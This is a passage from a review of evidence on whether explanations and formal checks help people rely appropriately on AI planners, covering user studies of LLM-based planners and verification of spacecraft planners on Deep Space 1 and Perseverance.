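Suppose that for each of 20 deliveries, a nurse chooses between the corridor and the service door, sees the robot's plan, and then makes a final choice. The robot's plan is sometimes wrong because its model doesn't include parked beds.

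| Her first choice | Robot's choice | Deliveries | Right final choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 10 | 10 |
| wrong | right | 6 | 3 |
| right | wrong | 4 | 1 |

She accepts 3 of the 6 corrections she needs, so her relative AI reliance is 0.5. She keeps her own choice in only 1 of the 4 cases where she should, so her relative self-reliance is 0.25. She ends up right in 14 of the 20 cases, as often as she would have been without the robot, while the robot alone was right in 16. Her final choice agrees with the robot's in 16 of the 20 cases. Eight of the 22 studies report this kind of agreement rate, but a reader can't tell from 80% agreement whether she agreed at the right times.

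### Ratings of planning assistants

Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, describe a planning assistant for people who don't know any formal language. It combines GPT-4 with a model checker:

1. The user describes a task and its rules in ordinary English, and the language model proposes a plan.
2. The language model also sorts the rules into types, such as fixed times and required orders, and writes each rule as a formula in linear temporal logic. VeriPlan translates the formulas back into English, and the user ticks the ones that match what she meant.
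3. The user sets a slider for each rule to decide how strictly it applies.
4. The language model translates the plan into the input language of PRISM, an existing model checker. The checker then tests the plan against the rules and lists any that it breaks.
5. The language model revises the plan, with up to three attempts in total. After that, the user can change the rules or the sliders and start again.

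The model checker applies fixed logic, but every rule and plan passes through a language model first. Users see only the English version of each formula, so they may approve a formula that means something else. For example, one of VeriPlan's templates turns "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" into a formula that, on its most natural reading, requires the party to happen at that time or later, so a plan with the party at midnight would pass.

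The sliders weaken the check further, because VeriPlan draws a sample of the rules for each check and a loosely set rule is less likely to be included. If a plan breaks such a rule, VeriPlan reports the violation to the user but still marks the plan as valid.

One of the test tasks is a version of the old puzzle of the farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. A family counsellor has to escort three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time, and one relative can't be left alone with either of the other two. In the example Lee and colleagues use to present the system, the first few plans fail, and the user lowers one rule to 50%.

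The user could have kept all her rules, because a plan with seven walks satisfies every one. The counsellor first takes across the relative who clashes with both others, then goes back for a second. She brings the first relative back to the waiting room, takes the third across, and returns for the first. A planner that searches exhaustively would have found this plan.

Twelve people, aged 19 to 48 and recruited through university mailing lists, tried VeriPlan. Each worked on two of three tasks (the family, a dinner with several dishes, and a weekly schedule) with four versions of the system. They rated the full version significantly higher than the bare language model on output quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not on ease of use. Removing the step in which users correct the rules lowered the same three ratings. Removing just the sliders significantly lowered only the usefulness rating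 ($p = 0.047$).

According to the interviews, five participants gave up after at most two attempts when they couldn't correct the rules, because they could see that the system had misread them. Six used the sliders to steer the language model, tightening the rules it kept breaking and loosening those it followed. One participant set the rule against relatives walking alone to 70% and described this as negotiating, although VeriPlan might then leave the rule out of a check. Four participants were unsure what the percentages did.

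When using the language model alone, eight participants complained about having to check the plans themselves, and one said they might have accepted a wrong answer if they had been paying less attention. Lee and colleagues didn't measure how many of the final plans were correct or how many faulty plans users accepted. Participants also knew which features they were using, and people may rate a system with a visible checker higher regardless of how good its plans are.

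*Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) tests a planner on the board game Risk, among other tasks, and also uses ratings to measure how people respond. A player describes a strategy in words, and a language model turns it into pairs of an intention and a constraint, such as "reinforce a border" and "place 5 troops on Territory A". The search then considers only moves that satisfy the constraint. Users rated the system significantly higher for transparency, usability, trust and agreement with their strategy ($p < 0.05$).

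Some separate evidence suggests that these plans deserved their better ratings. With each of six language models, the method placed troops closer to where human strategies put them than any of the ten alternatives did, though sometimes only slightly (0.59 against 0.60 on a measure of distance). It is good that people trusted better plans more, but this doesn't show whether a player would notice when the language model had turned her strategy into the wrong constraint.

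Satisfaction has a similar weakness. Krarup and colleagues report that a second user study demonstrated the benefits of their system, in which a user asks for alternative plans until she is satisfied with the explanation or the plan. But she may be satisfied too early, for instance when an imperfect planner shows her only a poor alternative.

### Full, contrastive or no explanation

An experiment needs a group that gets no explanations to show whether explanations help at all. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) included such a group. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent picks its actions from a prewritten tree of goals and ways to achieve them. A programmer writes this tree, so the agent doesn't search for a plan as a planner does, but users can still ask it why it did one thing and not another.

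In Winikoff's example, an agent gets its own staff card to fetch coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, including that a colleague isn't in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If someone asks why it used its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer has only two of those parts, that it had its own card and that it prefers to use it.

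The experiment used 104 of 161 responses from an online panel, with about 35 people in each group. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Depending on their group, they then read a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. These were the median trust ratings out of 5:

| Group | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | 3.5 | 3.67 |
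| No explanation | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full explanation | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The paper is inconsistent about the order of the two medians for full explanations, but they are the lowest in either order. Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones for both systems ($p = 0.009$ and $p = 0.042$). Neither kind differed significantly from giving no explanation.

In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less convinced that the system had done what it should than people who read none. Winikoff describes the system as trustworthy, so this extra doubt was misplaced. He suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off, and cites an earlier study in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations.

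Evidence that contrastive explanations improve understanding is weak. Participants rated their own understanding, and only one scenario showed a significant advantage over full explanations ($p = 0.041$). If the kind of explanation made no difference, six independent tests would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time.

Preferences also varied by scenario. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one compared the robot's action with tossing the pancake in the air. It therefore left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, which would have answered anyone wondering why the robot was flipping it at all. The nurse could also be left without an answer if the program guesses that she is asking about the service door when she wants to know why the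 robot loads first.

Winikoff's study also gives two reasons to be cautious about trust ratings in general. Participants who already trusted technology more gave both systems higher ratings (correlations of 0.52 and 0.38), so the ratings partly reflect people's existing trust in technology. And Winikoff excluded 27 of the 131 participants who had passed the attention checks, because their answers to a short and a long trust question differed by at least 2 points out of 10.

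### Recognising the best route

Model reconciliation assumes that people who receive the right corrections can recognise the best plan. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this assumption in 2018 with the search robot in the damaged building.

First, 22 people wrote explanations themselves. Each person got a teammate's faulty map and the true map with the robot's route, and marked on the faulty map whatever the teammate needed to know. Twelve could write as much as they liked, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

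People explain routes by correcting maps, at least when given two maps and asked for annotations, but they were more confident that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added the costs of alternative routes or pointed to a specific route that the teammate might have expected, much as a contrastive explanation does.

In the main experiment, 27 other people played the game as the commander, and each judged routes on 12 maps as optimal or merely workable. When a player asked for an explanation, the program chose at random whether to list all the differences, only those that affected the robot's actions, or the smallest complete set. Players who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly" able to make the right choice. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

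This experiment is the most direct evidence that model reconciliation improves understanding. However, the right answer after a complete explanation was always "optimal", so a player could have had a perfect score by giving that answer every time without reading the corrections. The partial explanations are a better test because on a few maps they proved only that the route would work, not that it was optimal, and players could still tell the difference. The experiment did not include people who judged the same routes without an explanation, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

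All the routes were possible, but the players didn't know this because the rules set a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible one. The experiment therefore can't show whether a convincing correction would lead a commander to accept an impossible route. The nurse faces this risk when a bed is blocking the corridor but the robot tells her that the corridor can be used.

### A planner that is wrong half the time

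*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did include wrong plans. Thirty people from an online panel judged two plans from each of four planners for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. They earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. The classical planner Fast Downward was always right. The other three used GPT-4o, and the researchers chose the tasks so that half of the plans were wrong.

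| Planner | Correct plans | Right decisions out of 2 | Final trust rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | all | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| Language model | half | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanations | half | 1.76 | not significantly different from the language model alone |
| Language model with revisions | half | 1.38 | 4.45 |

Participants trusted the perfect planner more than the unreliable one ($p < 0.001$), but after each plan from these two planners, the screen showed whether the plan had been correct. A nurse doesn't get this feedback and may find out that a plan was wrong only when the medicine fails to arrive.

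The difference in decisions between these two planners was not significant ($p = 0.071$), and it is hard to interpret because someone who accepted every plan would have scored 2 with the classical planner and 1 with the language model. The classical planner never errs, so its score of 1.76 means that people wrongly rejected 12% of its plans.

Explanations significantly raised the number of right decisions, from 1.52 to 1.76 ($p = 0.020$). But the researchers had written these explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it, for example that the robot had failed to move a ball to the right room. Participants read this before deciding, whereas with the plain language model they decided before they learned the answer. The experiment therefore compares people who had to find the errors themselves with people who had just read what the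 errors were.

The revision feature let users choose one of two lines in the plan, and the language model then rewrote everything from that line on. With the feature, users' trust was higher and their decisions were worse, although neither difference was significant. If the pattern is real, it is worrying, because the same language model wrote the revision and nothing had checked it. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan was better and looked at it less critically.

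### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied explanations that came from language models and could be as wrong as the answers. The tasks were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges, not planning problems. The 125 participants were high school graduates who mostly couldn't solve the questions. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and received 25 cents for every correct judgement.

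One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the long text that the language model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that text. The last two groups saw explanations that a language model wrote afterwards, with arguments only for the answer in one group and arguments on both sides in the other.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgements |
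|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and his colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it, but their figures don't support this, since false trust was highest in the group given no explanation. Only the arguments for the answer led people to accept more of the wrong answers, by about 4 percentage points. That group also accepted about 14 points more of the right ones.

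Arguments for and against look best in the table, since people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanations. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if those judgements were independent, a 7-point gap between groups that small could easily be chance. An experiment would need roughly 880 judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct judgements from 53.8% to 60.4%, and this one had about 200.

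The participants' opinions of the explanations are a better reason for caution, because a reader's satisfaction with an explanation is evidently a poor sign that the answer is right. Participants found 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though a different language model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful.

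These results apply only partly to planning. A language model can produce an equally fluent argument for load, go-door, unload, perhaps that the service door is quicker than the corridor. A nurse who doesn't know about the lock is in much the same position as a student who can't solve the exam question. But no simple program can check the student's answer, whereas a validator can reject the robot's plan at its second step, however good the argument for it sounds.

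### Small samples and borrowed tasks

Differences in what the experiments measured account for much of the apparent disagreement between them:

| Study | Participants | Ratings | Judgements with a right answer | Wrong output that users could accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues, game | 27 | yes | yes | suboptimal routes, no impossible ones |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 | yes | yes | yes |
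| Lee and colleagues | 12 | yes | no | yes, but not counted |
| Winikoff | 104 | yes | no | no |
| Palod and colleagues | 125 | yes | yes | yes |

The main evidence that explanations improve judgement comes from Chakraborti's game and Chen's experiment. In both, the explanations were true, because they came from the correct map or from researchers who knew the answer. A planner in a hospital can only offer explanations that are true of its model, which may be wrong. Winikoff's results and the ratings of VeriPlan show that a visible check or the form of an explanation can change what people think of a system, but they don't show that people then rely on it more wisely.

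For comparison, the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review had 309 participants on average. Their results were also mixed. Explanations often increased over-reliance, and those based on similar examples or on the most important features of a case had no clear effect on appropriate reliance. People did better when the system made them think first, for instance by asking for their decision before showing its advice, or when they could get a second opinion.

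Larger samples don't make the participants or tasks more realistic. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. The planning experiments were also artificial. Participants moved imaginary balls or read about imaginary pancakes, and lost a few cents or points for a mistake. A nurse knows her ward far better than these people knew their tasks, so she may catch errors that they missed. But she is also busier, and people put less effort into checking advice when the benefit of a correct answer seems small.

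### Would a validator's verdict change what people do?

Chen's explanations come closest to a validator's report because they state whether a plan is correct and name the action that failed. People who read them still made the wrong decision 12% of the time. They may have misread or disbelieved the explanations, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. VeriPlan shows users the actual result of a formal check, but the researchers recorded only users' opinions of it.

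None of these experiments compared an independent checker's verdict with the same claim from the planner, and none gave users a certificate that no plan exists or that a given plan is optimal. They therefore provide no evidence on whether formal guarantees make people rely on a planner more appropriately.

An experiment on this question would need plans that pass the check and still fail. For the medicine robot, it could use four situations:

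| Plan and situation | Validator's verdict | What the nurse should do |
|---|---|---|
| load, go-corridor, unload, with a clear corridor | valid, cost 6 | accept it |
| load, go-door, unload, with the door locked | invalid | reject it |
| load, open-door, go-door, unload, with a clear corridor | valid, cost 9 | ask for a cheaper plan |
| load, go-corridor, unload, with a bed in the corridor | valid, cost 6 | reject it |

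In the second situation the verdict should help, because a nurse who believes the door is unlocked would otherwise accept the plan. In the third, the word "valid" may keep her from asking whether the robot has a better route, which only a certificate or another planner could show. The last situation is the most dangerous, because she may defer to a screen that shows the plan as valid even if she has walked past the bed herself.

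Rewording the verdict as "valid if the corridor is clear" would remind the nurse of the assumption that matters, but somebody would have to know in advance which assumption that is. It might also make little difference, since showing an AI system's uncertainty had no clear effect on appropriate reliance in the research Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Asking the nurse whether the corridor is clear before showing her the verdict would probably work better, because she would have to think about the corridor before the verdict reassured her.

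## Planners in spacecraft and industry

Mistakes in the laboratory studies had little consequence for participants, but a bad plan can end a spacecraft's mission. Space engineers have therefore tested their planners heavily and published accounts of what still went wrong.

### Remote Agent and the deadlock of May 1999

In May 1999, NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe built to try out new technology. Remote Agent had three main parts: an onboard planner that turned goals into plans, an executive that carried out the plans by running many tasks at once, and a diagnosis program that worked out which components had failed.

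Two years earlier, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had used the model checker Spin to check part of the executive, but not the planner. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the group rewrote about 3,000 lines of Lisp by hand as a 500-line model, which took about 12 person-weeks. The checking took about another week and exposed five errors, one of them only an inefficiency. The executive's programmers acknowledged that testing would probably have missed them.

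One error was in a task that monitored the spacecraft and slept when nothing had changed. Suppose the medicine robot had a similar monitor for its tray:

1. The monitor checks the tray and finds the medicine there.
2. It looks at a counter of sensor signals, sees no new ones and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, somebody takes the medicine. The sensor sends a signal, but no task is waiting for it yet.
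4. The monitor falls asleep and misses the theft.

The remedy is to make the decision and the falling asleep a critical section, a stretch of code that no other task can interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. Early the next morning, engineers noticed that it had not switched off the ion engine as planned. Two tasks in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One of them had missed a signal that arrived between checking whether to wait and starting to wait, as in the 1997 error. The programmers had written this code after the 1997 check ended, in a part of the executive that nobody had model checked.

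Ordinary testing had not revealed the fault either. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the two tasks had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. A test run tries only one order of events, and the tester has little control over which one, whereas a model checker tries every order its model allows.

The engineers found the cause the same day and wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it. There had been too little time to test it, and the deadlock seemed unlikely to recur during a six-hour second run. Remote Agent had met about 70% of its test objectives before the deadlock and met the rest in the second run. Supporting software also unexpectedly failed to confirm a change in the ion engine, so Remote Agent's record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the real one, though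 this time the mismatch was harmless.

Havelund's group meanwhile tried to find the deadlock without help from the engineers who had already diagnosed it. One team read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Another modelled the suspicious part in Java, and a program translated the model for Spin, which reported the deadlock that weekend. The experiment is less impressive because members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997 and had narrowed down where to look before Spin confirmed their suspicion.

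The 1997 result is better evidence for model checking, because Spin found this kind of fault two years before it occurred in space. Havelund and colleagues write that a larger check might have prevented the deadlock, but they had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive. A plan validator could not have helped, because the fault was in the program that carried out the plan.

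### Testing the planner on Deep Space 1

The Remote Agent team relied on conventional tests for the planner. They varied the initial state and goals so that every pair of parameter values occurred in some test. These tests exposed most of the 211 planner problems reported in 1998.

In 1999 the team found more problems outside these tests, mostly cases where the planner ran out of time. One depended on a combination of three quantities: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of a turn. Tests that cover every pair of values can easily miss a problem that needs a particular combination of three.

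Nayak and his colleagues then used their knowledge of the domain model to choose better tests. They identified 25 moments at which starting planning slightly earlier or later would change the plan's structure. They ran 88 tests at, near and between these moments and found two more bugs. The results also indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

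The planner still surprised them in flight. Its search took a different path from the one they had seen on the ground, because the file of asteroids to photograph was different, but the resulting plan was correct. This is encouraging, though one correct plan for an unexpected task is weak evidence of how often the planner would succeed on others.

### An onboard planner for a Mars rover

NASA's Perseverance rover has been on Mars since February 2021. On most earlier rover missions, people scheduled each day's activities by hand and allowed generous time for them. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) reports that activities on the Curiosity rover took on average 28% less time than predicted. The rover then sat idle until the next fixed starting time.

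Perseverance's onboard planner, in use since 5 October 2023, can start the next activity early or let the rover sleep to save energy. It does scheduling, which means choosing times for given activities, and this is a narrower problem than the one the medicine robot's planner solves. People on Earth choose the activities and set their priorities and constraints, and the planner decides when to carry out each one, when to wake the rover and when to heat its instruments.

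*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes the rover's scheduler as priority-first and non-backtracking. It places activities in order of importance and never moves one it has already placed. This can give a worse schedule than a full search, but the rover's processor is slow. According to *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025), a modern mobile phone has 50 times its computing power.

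A simple algorithm is also easier to analyse. The developers showed that it always terminates, because every part of it works on a bounded input. They also left out a feature that would have adjusted the time reserved for each scheduling run, because the gain did not justify the extra software and testing.

Reich and Chien mention code reviews, programs that search code for common errors, and extensive testing, but no model checking of the planner. The team tested it in four setups:

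| Setup | Planner software | Other flight software | Flight computer | Rover hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | real | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Workstation | real | real | simulated | simulated |
| Mission testbed | real | real | real | simulated |
| Vehicle testbed | real | real | real | real |

Most of the official tests ran on workstations at eight times real speed. The team completed 182 test cases and opened 59 problem reports. They dropped a planned series of tests with randomly varied conditions because the rover had by then been on Mars for about 500 sols (Martian days), and they could adapt its real plans instead. Those plans reflect normal days, so dropping the random tests may have left out kinds of days that the rover had not yet experienced.

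### Earning the operators' trust

The engineers introduced the planner gradually. They tried its basic functions on Mars three times between May and July 2023, and more than 150 staff completed a training course before regular use began. At first, the ground software added extra constraints to every plan, so that activities kept their order and could shift only slightly. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) report in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* that agreeing on the new process and earning trust were often harder than developing the software.

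Before a plan goes to Mars, a simulator built from the rover's own software validates the plan file and simulates its execution. The simulator has to use predicted temperatures and battery charge, so the real schedule may differ from the simulated one. The onboard planner can respond to a cold morning by heating an instrument for longer, which a fixed schedule could not do.

Chien (2025) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that by 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols. The mission had returned to fixed schedules only during conjunction, when the Sun disrupts radio contact with Mars. In slides from February 2025, Reich and Chien counted six anomalies in flight, none of which had forced a return to fixed schedules.

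In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, the planner's developers found that 96% of optional activities, which run only if enough resources are left, succeeded. These activities added about 7.7% to the regular activities. The results do not show how much the planner improved the mission, since operators might have fitted some of the optional activities into a fixed schedule too. They also do not show which precaution mattered most, because the same planner was analysed, tested and introduced gradually.

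### Why an activity is missing from the schedule

Perseverance's operators also use Copilot, a scheduler on Earth with the same core algorithm. If Copilot puts an activity at an impossible time, users can usually see which constraint is missing, but if it leaves an activity out, the reason is much harder to find. Agrawal and colleagues built Crosscheck to explain such omissions.

Crosscheck first looks for the point in the priority order where the missing activity stops fitting. It reruns the scheduler with the missing activity and only the more important half of the activities ranked above it. If the missing activity still fits, the obstacle comes later in the order, and otherwise it comes earlier. Crosscheck halves the range each time, so it needs about six reruns for 64 activities. The user then knows that changing activities after that point won't help.

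Crosscheck next works out which constraints conflict. Each constraint allows the activity at certain times, and the scheduler needs a time that satisfies all of them. Suppose a hospital schedules a six-minute delivery by the medicine robot under these constraints:

| Constraint | Available times |
|---|---|
| Nurse on the ward | 9:00 to 9:20 |
| Pharmacy open | 9:10 to 9:40 |
| Robot free | 9:00 to 9:10, and 9:20 to 10:00 |

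Any two of the constraints leave enough time for the delivery, but all three together leave none, because the robot is busy during the only ten minutes when the nurse and the pharmacy are both available. Crosscheck tests single constraints first, then pairs, then sets of three, and stops when it finds a conflict. In realistic rover plans, no conflict had involved more than three constraints. The result is a minimal conflict like those Eifler and colleagues compute for a user's wishes, except that here the constraints concern one activity's place in a partly filled schedule.

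Some activities fail for other reasons, such as too little energy. Perseverance's battery charges only while the rover sleeps, so activities much earlier in the day may have used the energy. Crosscheck lists the energy use of all earlier activities, largest first, and the operator can try moving one. The 2020 version did not suggest specific changes.

An explanation from Crosscheck also does not prove that the activity was impossible. The scheduler never moves an activity after placing it, so placing the activities in a different order might have left room for all of them. In the hospital example, moving the robot's other job by ten minutes would make the delivery possible. Crosscheck shows the user where to look for such a change.

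Agrawal and her colleagues held weekly sessions in which the mission's science planners used Crosscheck on failed activities. In most cases, the planners could see from its short notes what needed to change. People without a background in scheduling didn't know terms such as "valid intervals", and new users needed training. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) describes Crosscheck as part of the ground system that supported daily operations in March 2021. Connell and colleagues still included it among the mission's tools in 2025.

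This is stronger evidence of usefulness than ratings of imaginary plans, because the users were professionals working on the kind of problem they handle at work. But none of these accounts reports how many failures operators diagnosed correctly, or how long they took with and without Crosscheck. A simple test would be to give the same failed plans to one group of operators with Crosscheck and another without it.

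### TUPLES: five industries and a laboratory

The EU project TUPLES, which ran for three years from October 2022, aimed to make planning and scheduling trustworthy in manufacturing, aircraft operations, waste collection, energy management and sport. Its applications included helping pilots divert a flight and football scouts decide which players to watch. For each application, the researchers wrote a formal specification, chose measures of success and built a simulator, according to CORDIS.

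The project contributed several of the methods for checking learned policies, including Vinzent and colleagues' safety proofs and Eisenhut and colleagues' tests for wasteful plans. CORDIS also lists a decision tool for the ground logistics of Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft, which the researchers demonstrated in 2025, and a study of what people in aerospace manufacturing want from explanations.

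The project's best-known figure, a 10% reduction in manufacturing time, was an estimate by Airbus, not a result. It appeared in a report on the period up to March 2024, when the researchers had only started preliminary evaluations, and referred to methods that the project "will develop". The report also listed fewer waste trucks on the road and less stress for pilots as expected benefits, but included no measurements of either.

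The closing summary of TUPLES (2026) reports 68 scientific publications and states that the project demonstrated and evaluated its methods in a laboratory environment. It gives no measured saving for any of the five areas, so it does not show whether Airbus's estimate is correct. Only a factory trial could test that estimate.

None of these accounts of Remote Agent, Perseverance or TUPLES reports a field study comparing a planner with and without formal checks or explanations. Such a study would be difficult on Mars because there is only one Perseverance and each of its days is different. A waste company with many similar routes could give the explanations to half of its dispatchers and compare how often each group overrides good and bad schedules.
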